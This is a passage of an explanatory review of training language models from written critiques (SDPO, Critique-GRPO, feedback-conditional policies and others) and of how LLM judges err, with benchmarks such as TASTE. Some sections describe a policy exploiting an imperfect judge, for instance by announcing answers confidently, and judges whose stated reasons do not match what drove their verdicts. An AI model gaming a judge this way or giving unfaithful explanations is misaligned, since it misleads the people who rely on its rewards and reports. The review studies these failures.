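The importance weights cause a different problem. On questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 142 per answer, which corresponds to a factor of about $10^{62}$. With weights on this scale, a few answers would determine the whole update. Song and colleagues therefore drop the weights and use

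$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_1^i - b_0\right)\nabla \log \pi\left(y_1^i \mid x_0\right)$$

where $r_1^i$ is the reward of second attempt $i$. This is no longer an unbiased estimate of $\nabla J$. With the weights, subtracting a baseline makes no difference on average, but without them it affects what the model learns. The model now imitates second attempts that beat the average first attempt and moves away from those that fall below it. In experiments on Knights and Knaves and a set of mathematics problems, this version did better than versions with clipped weights, with the second-attempt baseline, or with plain imitation of correct second attempts.

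The prompt also tells the model not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt. This makes the second attempt read like an unaided answer, which is necessary for the model to reproduce it without a critique.

### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to write the critic's text itself. It adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts:

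$$-\log \pi\left(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0\right)$$

where $c_0$ is the critique. A critique provides a training signal for each of its tokens, even when every answer is wrong and the rewards provide none. If only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers succeed, a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples to tell from rewards alone in which direction to change a parameter. The untrained model solved 0.1 per cent of one type of puzzle, so it would need about a thousand.

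It is less obvious why learning to criticise should improve the answers. Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that sparse rewards barely affect, but they do not prove that these changes raise the reward. The model can also criticise and revise its own answers at test time, though in their experiments the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

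### What the gains can be attributed to

The learner was Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The table shows the quality of first attempts, made without a critique. The mathematics rows used different training data, and the last two rows show scores from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
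|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

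Each puzzle test has 200 problems, so the standard errors are at most 0.035, and the leads of more than 0.4 on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path are very unlikely to be chance. On Binary Matrix, ordinary GRPO applied to both attempts did almost as well as the new methods. The gains in mathematics are much smaller.

Fixed checks score the puzzles and mathematics, while LLM judges score the writing. There is some reason to be careful with the judges' scores, because a large gain on one judge's scale may not carry over to another's. A rival method that only rewrites the model's prompt raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25, well above GRPO, but it scored 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model.

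To test whether the content of the critiques matters, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content helps. But it comes from a model about 30 times the size of the learner. In a published Shortest Path example, the learner says no route exists, and the critique lists every square on the correct route. In a mathematics example, the critique includes the correct final sum. The critic's prompt contains no reference answer, so the larger model worked out these solutions itself. GRPO without critiques has no access to that model. Some of the gain may therefore come from a strong model passing its solutions to a weak one. A comparison with training on the strong model's own solutions would show how much.

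### Corrected answers inside the group

Zhang and colleagues built the training method Critique-GRPO on their tests of critiques. It has the model revise its answers only when every first attempt at a question has failed, because GRPO alone would then provide no training signal. Critique-GRPO scores the revisions and adds some of them to the group of first attempts, choosing correct ones first. If one correct revision joins eight wrong attempts, the mean reward is 0.11, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each wrong attempt gets −0.11. The method also gives more weight to revision tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability.

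With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 47.08 per cent across eight reasoning benchmarks, against 42.66 for the best version of GRPO. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 68.26 and 64.46. Zhang and colleagues then tested the parts of the method on the 7-billion-parameter model by adding them one at a time. Critiques with a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. Even with critiques that stated only that the solution was wrong, the average was 44.62.

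The lead also depends heavily on two small tests. Critique-GRPO solved nine more of the 40 problems from AMC, another mathematics competition, and two more of the 30 from AIME. Because every benchmark counts equally in the average, these eleven problems account for about four fifths of the lead.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that puts all the failed attempts at a question and their critiques into one prompt so that the model can combine ideas from several attempts. If a revision earns the full reward, it can replace one of the failed answers in the group. GOLF also uses the revisions' rewards to train the model to revise well.

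Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing, with GPT-4o judging all the results. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF averaged 69.26, against 67.08 for the best rival and 66.96 for Critique-GRPO. With the Llama model the lead was larger, 50.19 to 40.92, but nearly half of it comes from a single length-corrected win rate of 69.67. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues put GOLF's final advantage over another baseline on the same measure at 12.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with that win rate.

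### Judging every token in hindsight

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) needs no second attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the model its feedback and compute how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. The same model thus acts as student, without the feedback, and as teacher, with it. Training reduces the difference between the two at every token:

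$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, since otherwise the teacher could learn to ignore the feedback. The gradient is a policy gradient in which a possible next token $v$ has the advantage

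$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The advantage for the "+ 1" is then $\log(0.1/0.8)$, or about −2.1. Tokens unrelated to the feedback, such as the function's name, get advantages near 0, whereas GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

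In the main experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback was the output of the test program, such as the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, and GRPO reached 41.2 per cent. During training, both methods used half of the tests that determined the final score. A program measured the results, so a judge's taste cannot explain the gain. But because the feedback was accurate, the experiment shows little about critiques written by a language model.

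The loss contains no reward, but test results still influence it. If another attempt at the same problem passed the tests, the teacher can be shown that attempt as a correct solution. In a separate comparison, SDPO reached 39.9 per cent with only the test output, 42.6 with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3 with both. Test output alone was no better than GRPO, although these runs were somewhat shorter. To do clearly better, SDPO also needed solutions that had passed a fixed check.

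Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that all its tokens got the same one. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, which suggests that both the extra information and its placement on individual tokens help.

SDPO had mixed results on science questions without any text feedback, where the teacher saw only correct solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, SDPO scored 80.0 per cent in chemistry after five hours of training, compared with 57.5 per cent for the better version of GRPO. In biology, SDPO scored 52.8 per cent and GRPO scored 55.8 per cent.

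### Critiques as conditions

A feedback-conditional policy learns which answers go with which feedback. Luo and colleagues put the critique $c$ in front of the question $x$ and train the model to reproduce the answer $o$ that received it, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\right]$$

No reward weights this objective. Its optimum follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi^*(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o')}$$

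where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the answers and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that answer $o$ receives critique $c$. Suppose the model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, and the critic praises 90 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. When asked for an answer that earns praise, the trained policy should be right with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66$$

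Luo and colleagues then repeat the process. The policy writes answers that should earn praise, the critic comments on them, and training continues on the new pairs. In the example, a second round would raise the success rate to about 0.90. But if the critic praised one kind of wrong answer as often as correct answers, more rounds would never make that kind of answer rarer relative to correct ones.

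The model learns to match its answers to the condition. On MATH500 it solved 68.5 per cent of problems when the condition was praise and 17.1 per cent when it was harsh criticism. Before this training, it solved 63.8 per cent.

This study contains one of the fairest comparisons between text and scores, because GPT-5-nano supplied both in the same reply. The feedback-conditional policy learned from the critiques, while GRPO used the scores as rewards. On average over five mathematics benchmarks, the policy solved 38.7 per cent of problems and GRPO solved 38.4 per cent. This is effectively a tie, especially since changing the batch size moved the policy's own result by 3.4 points. The critiques may contain much more information than the scores, but this did not lead to higher accuracy in this experiment.

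To prepare the data, Luo and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect answer for each training problem, and they used the scores to find the positive critiques that later served as conditions. The method therefore uses scalar rewards to select examples, but not in its objective.

### A coach in place of a judge

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Experiential Learning, a method for open-ended tasks, which have no fixed check. Usually, an LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and training uses the score. In Experiential Learning, the same model instead acts as a coach and turns its assessment into general advice for similar tasks. For example, after reading a dull chapter for a travel guide to Morocco, the coach advises the writer to support abstract claims with sensory details.

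The advice $e$ goes into the prompt of a teacher, usually a frozen copy of the original model. The policy then learns to match the teacher along its own answers, with a loss similar to SDPO's:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Ye and colleagues compared this with GRPO on the judge's scores, using the same feedback model and rubrics. WildChat is a set of held-out prompts from real users, and WildBench is a benchmark they did not use in training.

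| Policy and feedback model | WildChat, score | WildChat, coach | WildBench, score | WildBench, coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, itself | 79.2 | 80.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | 80.4 | 80.7 | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, itself | 76.0 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPT-4o | 76.8 | 78.2 | 40.3 | 46.2 |

When three further benchmarks are included, the coach did better in 18 of 20 comparisons. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and gave all of these scores, and in half of the comparisons it also guided the training. Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator. Both methods used the same feedback model, so a bias towards that model's preferences need not favour the coach, but the results still reflect only language models' judgements.

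Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to the amount of information in the feedback. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of advice could carry about 17,600. They note that the larger figure is the channel's capacity, and that the useful information may be far smaller. One of their experiments suggests it is. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildChat score rose from 64.8 to 67.7 with GRPO and to 68.6 with the coach. When the teacher saw only the rubric, with no comment on the policy's answer, the score was 68.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rubric's description of a good answer, and the coach's comments on the individual answer added only half a point.

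### When learning from text makes a model worse

Training a model only to imitate critiques can make it much less accurate. When Luo and colleagues trained a model this way on brief comments from GPT-5-nano, its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on step-by-step critiques, and its accuracy on their own set of benchmarks rose slightly, from 32.0 to 34.8 per cent. The greater detail in Zhang and colleagues' critiques probably explains much of the difference. Song and colleagues' feedback modelling also trains a model to imitate critiques, but it trains on rewards at the same time.

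A teacher that reads critiques can also drift from the task. Ye and colleagues gave their teacher the judge's full assessment instead of the coach's advice. The policy's WildChat score still rose, but its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 68.0 to 64.6 per cent. They think the teacher had begun to write like a reviewer and the policy copied that style. When they also included the policy's answer in the teacher's prompt, training broke down within a few steps.

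Updating the teacher is also risky. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with the latest policy after each pass through the data, the WildChat score rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but IFEval accuracy fell from 83.5 per cent before training to 74.9. Mixing in general prompts brought IFEval accuracy back up to 79.9. SDPO reached at most 36.1 per cent before training diverged when the teacher always used the student's current weights, compared with 48.8 per cent when the teacher was frozen. Teachers that changed slowly did slightly better than the frozen one.

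SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did worse than GRPO. On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as more efficient reasoning, and accuracy did rise on most of these tasks, but shorter reasoning could hurt on problems that need many steps. Luo and colleagues found a harmful case. When the conditions included praise for conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Ye and colleagues cite several 2026 studies of how self-distillation can go wrong, including one by Kim and colleagues with the title *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*

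### What one false critique does

Suppose a solution fails because of an error in step 5, but the critic blames step 3, which was correct. A model that follows the critique breaks step 3 and leaves the error in step 5, so its revision is also wrong. The table applies when any reward comes from a fixed check.

| Method | What happens in training | Fate of the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from second attempts | The revision earns 0, so training makes it less likely or, if all first attempts failed, leaves it alone | Filtered out |
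| Critique-GRPO, GOLF | The revision earns 0, so training never reinforces it | Filtered out |
| Feedback modelling | The model learns to write the same false criticism | Imitated |
| SDPO | The correct tokens in step 3 become less likely | Imitated |
| Feedback-conditional policy | The model learns that this wrong solution goes with criticism | Mostly harmless |
| Experiential Learning | The policy moves towards a teacher that follows the false advice | Imitated |

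The critic's mistake doesn't harm the feedback-conditional policy here, because the solution deserved criticism, though for a different reason. Undeserved praise would harm it, because the model would learn to produce the wrong solution when asked for a good one. A single such error has little effect among thousands of examples, and Bayes' rule determines how much.

Dilution also limits the damage from false advice in Experiential Learning, but a confident teacher influences the student out of proportion to its share of the advice. Suppose 30 per cent of the advice is false, and the correct token has a probability of 0.9 under a teacher with good advice and 0.01 under one with false advice. The student minimises its average loss by matching the average of the teachers' log-odds, which gives the correct token a probability of 0.54. Averaging the teachers' probabilities instead would give 0.63.

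The Python example in SDPO shows that feedback can directly override a question. The user asked for all the numbers from 1 to n, which would normally include n. The feedback excludes n, and the loss trains the model to exclude it the next time it sees the original question. The update would be the same if the critic who gave the feedback were mistaken.

The reward filter also lets through bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. In one of Song and colleagues' published Knights and Knaves examples, the critique recommends using truth tables and searching for contradictions. In its second attempt, the model writes that it will do both, does neither, and then lists all five characters' roles correctly. This attempt receives the full reward, so self-distillation would make the same flawed reasoning more likely in a first attempt.

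The filter is weaker still when the reward comes from the critic. One version of Critique-GRPO takes the reward from the verdict at the end of the critique. If the critic wrongly approves a solution, that solution gets a reward of 1, and the method skips revisions because it counts the question as solved. In GOLF's open-ended experiments, the same Qwen model wrote the critiques and gave the rewards, so it could give a high score to a revision that followed its own mistaken advice.

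## How often LLM judges are wrong, and in what ways

A numeric reward can filter out false critiques only if the reward is correct. On open-ended tasks, the reward usually comes from an LLM judge. Researchers can measure a judge's errors on a fixed set of answers, before any policy has adapted to the judge's weaknesses.

### From a prompt to a reward

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested language models as judges of proposals for AI safety research. In the main test, each model had to predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher had scored higher. Their published prompts show how such a judge works:

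1. The prompt describes the judge's role and the researchers' rubric, then presents the two proposals.
2. The judge writes 80 to 120 words of reasoning.
3. It adds the probability that the first proposal got the higher score.
4. A program extracts this number from the reply and ignores the reasoning.
5. The judge compares the same proposals again in the opposite order.

Suppose the judge gives proposal A a 0.62 probability of being better than B when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average is 0.535, so A wins. In a training run, A might earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, although the two were almost tied.

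The prompt has the judge write its reasoning before the number so that the reasoning can influence the number. But many current models think at length before they write any part of the reply. The short paragraph of reasoning may then justify a choice the model has already made.

When a question has a known answer, the judge's prompt can include it. The judge then only has to check whether the response's answer is equivalent, which is much easier than solving the problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for open-weight models, used this method on two collections of test questions and had its judges mark each response as correct or incorrect.

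### Scores, choices and checklists

Judges differ in the form of their verdict, and each form loses something different.

| Verdict | Example | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 3.4 out of 5 | The reasons, and whether 3.4 would mean the same for another answer |
| Pairwise choice | A is better than B | How much better A is, and whether either is any good |
| Rubric checklist | 9 of 10 criteria met | Any quality or fault that is not on the list |

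A pairwise judge doesn't need a stable scale, but it takes many more calls. For GRPO with eight answers to a prompt, scoring each answer alone takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. The judge's choices may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each answer then has one win, so all three get the same reward.

Checklists make it easier to see why an answer lost marks, but somebody has to choose the criteria and their weights. A proposal that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria gets 0.9, even if the criterion it fails is whether the experiment is possible.

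Baig and colleagues compared single scores with pairwise choices on the same proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best judge they tested, agreed with the researchers on 58 per cent of pairs when it scored proposals one at a time and 60 per cent when it saw them together. Giving Fable 5 the human raters' rubric made more difference, since it reached only 46 per cent without it. The rubric also raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 40 to 55 per cent, but it raised Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by only one percentage point.

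### Changes that should not alter a verdict

If a judge prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after the two swap places. Baig and colleagues measured how far the probability moved on average when they swapped the proposals and when they asked again in the same order. The table shows six of their 19 models.

| Judge | Agreement with researchers (%) | Shift after a swap (points) | Shift after asking again (points) |
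|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 48 | 17 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 24 | 19 |

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both shift by 10 points when the answers are swapped (second-to-last column), but Haiku shifts just as much when nothing has changed (last column), so its shift is probably random variation. Most of Opus 4.6's shift seems to come from the order of the answers. A study that only swapped the answers would have reported the same bias for both.

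Averaging a judge's scores over the two orders removes a preference for the first position, but it can't recover a judgement that the preference has overridden. A judge that always gives the first proposal 0.9 and the second 0.1 ends up with 0.5 for both. Across the 19 models, those whose scores shifted more after a swap tended to agree less with the researchers (a correlation of −0.46), even though the accuracy figures already average over both orders.

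The same approach works for other irrelevant features. A researcher can test for a bias towards length by padding an answer with repetition, and for a bias towards style by rewriting the same content in a more confident tone. To test whether the judge favours answers that agree with the user, the researcher can give the user one opinion in one version of the prompt and the opposite opinion in another. Each test also requires repeated runs of the unedited prompt to measure how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

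A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to isolate, because a model's answers may really be better than its rivals'. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of judges for the psychological safety of chat assistants, has a suitable design. Three judges (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score the same 3,000 messages from GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models. All three use the same prompt, sampling temperature and program for extracting scores.

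Suppose that one of these judges gave its own family's messages an average score of 8.0 and other families' messages 7.0, while the other two judges gave them averages of 7.6 and 7.0 respectively. Then 0.6 of the one-point lead would be quality that all three judges recognise, and the remaining 0.4 would be evidence of self-preference. Without the other two judges' scores, the whole lead might look like bias or like merit. This calculation still does not detect any preference that all three judges share.

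Self-preference of this kind cannot explain the errors in *TASTE*, where Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

### Disagreement among judges

Developers often combine several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. *Safety Direction Adapter* labelled about 280,000 responses by majority vote of Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. All three gave the same label to only about 22 per cent of responses. Pairs of judges agreed on between 36 and 53 per cent, with Qwen and Gemma agreeing least.

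These figures give a minimum error rate without any human labels. If each response has one right label, at least one judge is wrong whenever two disagree. Qwen and Gemma disagreed on about 64 per cent of responses, so at least one of them must have been wrong on at least about 32 per cent of all responses. These models are fairly small, and a stronger panel would probably agree more often.

A majority vote can hide judges' errors. On a yes-or-no question, three judges always produce a majority, even if they all guess at random, and they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Tayal and colleagues describe the same limit in debates between models, where shared biases lead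 to a consensus that adds nothing.

High agreement is therefore ambiguous, while low agreement reliably indicates errors.

### When the explanation and the verdict come apart

A judge's explanation is an unreliable check on its verdict, because the judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason or give a sensible explanation for a verdict that something else produced. To find out whether a stated reason affected the verdict, a researcher has to change what the reason cites and see whether the verdict changes. If a judge marks an answer down for an error in step 3, for instance, correcting that step should raise the score. If the score stays the same, the error was probably not what lowered it. A researcher can also add an error to a sound answer and check whether the judge lowers the score and identifies the right step.

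Baig and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Every proposal in *TASTE* responded to a question, such as why defences against attacks fail once a product is in use, and the rubric told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Fable 5 classified the explanations of five leading models and found that 42 per cent rested mainly on the question when both proposals in a pair answered the same one, compared with 5 per cent when they answered different ones.

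When the researchers then hid the question, the five models' average accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs with a shared question and did not change on the other pairs. The explanations are worth reading, since they had correctly pointed to something that was distorting the verdicts.

The explanations were a poor guide to the size of the distortion. Opus 4.8 cited the question in 56 per cent of its explanations and Opus 5 in 31 per cent, yet hiding the question raised Opus 5's accuracy by 17 points and Opus 4.8's by only 11. Haiku 4.5, which was not among the five, cited the question about half the time, and its accuracy fell from 67 to 50 per cent without it. With 18 pairs, such differences between models may be due to chance. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, because verdicts that change from wrong to right can cancel out verdicts that change from right to wrong. Counting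 changed verdicts would be more direct.

Another of their experiments shows that a judge can have useful information and not use it. They asked the five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The table gives the range of correlations across the models.

| The model's rating of | Correlation with its own verdict | Correlation with the researchers' choice |
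|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models' verdicts followed their assessments of importance, which had little to do with what the researchers preferred. The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices much better but had almost no connection with the models' verdicts. An explanation based on importance might therefore describe a verdict faithfully and still give a bad reason for it.

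Extra information can also lead a judge to reason about the wrong thing. When Baig and colleagues included examples of the researchers' past ratings in the prompt, some of the judges' explanations profiled the rater. In one, the judge called a researcher "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the kinds of project this person tends to mark down. Such reasoning can help to predict a score without assessing the research. The examples raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59 to 66 per cent but lowered Opus 5's from 51 to 41 per cent.

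### Does writing a critique first make the score better?

A *reward model* is a language model trained on people's choices between answers, and it usually outputs only a score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model write a critique before scoring an answer. Their method, Critic-RM, was 3.7 to 7.3 per cent more accurate than standard reward models and LLM judges at predicting which answer is preferred.

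The standard model learns from pairs in which people preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$. If $r$ is the score, it treats the probability of that preference as

$$p(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + e^{r(y^-)}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent probability of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent probability. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the scores measure how much better one answer is than the other, but not whether either is good. GRPO can work with such scores because it subtracts the group's mean from each one.

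Critic-RM keeps this formula but computes each score from the answer and a critique of it. To obtain critiques without a stronger teacher, Yu and colleagues have the untrained model write several for each answer, each with a mark from 1 to 10. They keep a pair of answers only if the one that people preferred has the higher average mark. The model then either summarises the surviving critiques or ranks them and keeps the best. Training combines a loss for writing critiques, $\ell_c$, with a loss for predicting preferences, $\ell_r$:

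$$\lambda(t)\, \ell_c + \left(1 - \lambda(t)\right) \ell_r$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 at first, so the model learns only to write critiques. The weight falls during the last pass through the data, when the model learns to score. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from many varied examples, while reward models tend to overfit after more than one pass. Once trained, the model can write several critiques of one answer and average the resulting scores.

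The filter checks whether a critique's marks agree with people's preferences, but not whether its criticisms are correct. Suppose people preferred answer A because answer B contains a false date. A critique that gives B a low mark for a nonexistent grammatical error passes the filter, as does one that identifies the false date, so the model learns to write both kinds. The filter also discards the pairs where the model's marks disagree with people's preferences, which are the pairs where the model most needs correction.

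Using the critiques to correct flawed reasoning improved accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 per cent, which is some evidence that they contain real information. But the gain in predicting preferences came from the whole procedure, including its filtering and training schedule, so it doesn't show how much writing a critique would by itself help any given judge.

Results for judges without such training are mixed. When Baig and colleagues let Fable 5 reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent on pairs and from 46 to 58 per cent with single scores. None of the other judges (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3) improved in both formats. All of these judges wrote a short explanation in every condition, so the experiment compares more reasoning with less, not with none.

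More reasoning can't supply facts that the judge lacks. Tayal and colleagues report that models correct themselves less well when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the response, and that a separately trained critic gives better results.

### Tasks with known answers

When the correct answer is known, researchers can count how often a judge rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepts is its *false-positive rate*, which can differ greatly between kinds of wrong answer.

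A judge that is 90 per cent accurate can still give most of its rewards to wrong solutions. Suppose a policy solves 5 per cent of hard problems, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and rejects 90 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong solutions.

Training may still go in the right direction if the judge's errors are scattered, because a correct solution is nine times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. But if all 95 wrong solutions that the judge accepted share a trick, such as announcing the answer with great confidence, then that trick earns more total reward than solving the problem does. Researchers can't detect this from the judge's average error rate on a fixed set of answers unless they break it down by type of mistake.

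Known answers also provide training data for judges. Yu and colleagues had Llama models write several solutions to each math problem and treated those with the correct result as preferred. These labels are easy to produce, but they don't reflect the quality of the reasoning.

### Tasks without known answers

Research proposals have no answer key, so *TASTE* relies on the judgement of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored the three proposals written for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first they agreed on only 53 per cent of preferences, barely more than chance. After the discussion, agreement reached 68 per cent among judgements in which the rater was strongly confident.

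The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart out of five. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues checked whether scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair favoured the same proposal. They did 77 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

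Fable 5 matched the labels on 60 per cent of pairs, and the other 18 models scored between 41 and 59 per cent. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although both ranked among the best on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests evidently does not guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

Even the best result is uncertain, because each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If 19 judges guessed independently on all 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60 per cent. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs with different questions when the questions were visible, which is harder to attribute to luck. On the 18 pairs with a shared question, it scored only 31 per cent.

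The labels contain errors too, which limits how well any judge could score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher identifies it independently with the same probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives $q \approx 0.87$. A perfect judge would match the labels on 87 per cent of pairs, and a judge that matches 60 per cent would be right about 64 per cent of the time. Noise in the labels therefore explains little of Fable 5's shortfall. The pairs themselves point the same way. Where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, Fable 5 still matched it only 64 per cent of the time.

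Some of the difficulty may come from how Baig and colleagues chose the proposals. Opus 4.6 wrote several candidates for each question, and graders based on the same model picked the best. This removed many of the proposals that Opus 4.6 could recognise as weak, and perhaps those that similar models could. The remaining differences would be ones that such judges tend to miss. The same models might do better on an unfiltered collection that included some obviously bad proposals.

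A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A judge with more time and access to the literature might disagree with them and be right.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that about 17 per cent of the disagreement came from one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23 per cent came from different predictions, such as whether a technique would generalise, which running the project could settle. But 21 per cent came from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently, and no experiment would show which weights are right.

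Other benchmarks take their labels from sources other than raters' immediate preferences. SoundnessBench, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests whether 12 models can tell if a research idea is methodologically sound. It uses 1,099 real proposals with labels derived from reviewers' assessments, and experts separately judged 327 of them from the proposal alone. Soundness is a narrower question than overall merit, so differences in how people weigh criteria should cause less disagreement.

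*TastyBench*, from 2025, tests whether models can predict which of two papers will gather citations faster, an outcome that can be observed. Frontier models at the time were "quite bad" at this. But the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's value, so a judge that predicted them perfectly might still choose the wrong research.

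## Whether judges' scores and statements of likelihood are calibrated

A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time would be more useful if it showed which of its verdicts to distrust. Developers could then ignore the doubtful ones or pass them to a person. This works only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rely on judges' confidence without checking it, even though most benchmarks contain the data needed to check it.

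### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a judge accepts 200 answers with a confidence of 0.9 each, and 150 of them are right. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

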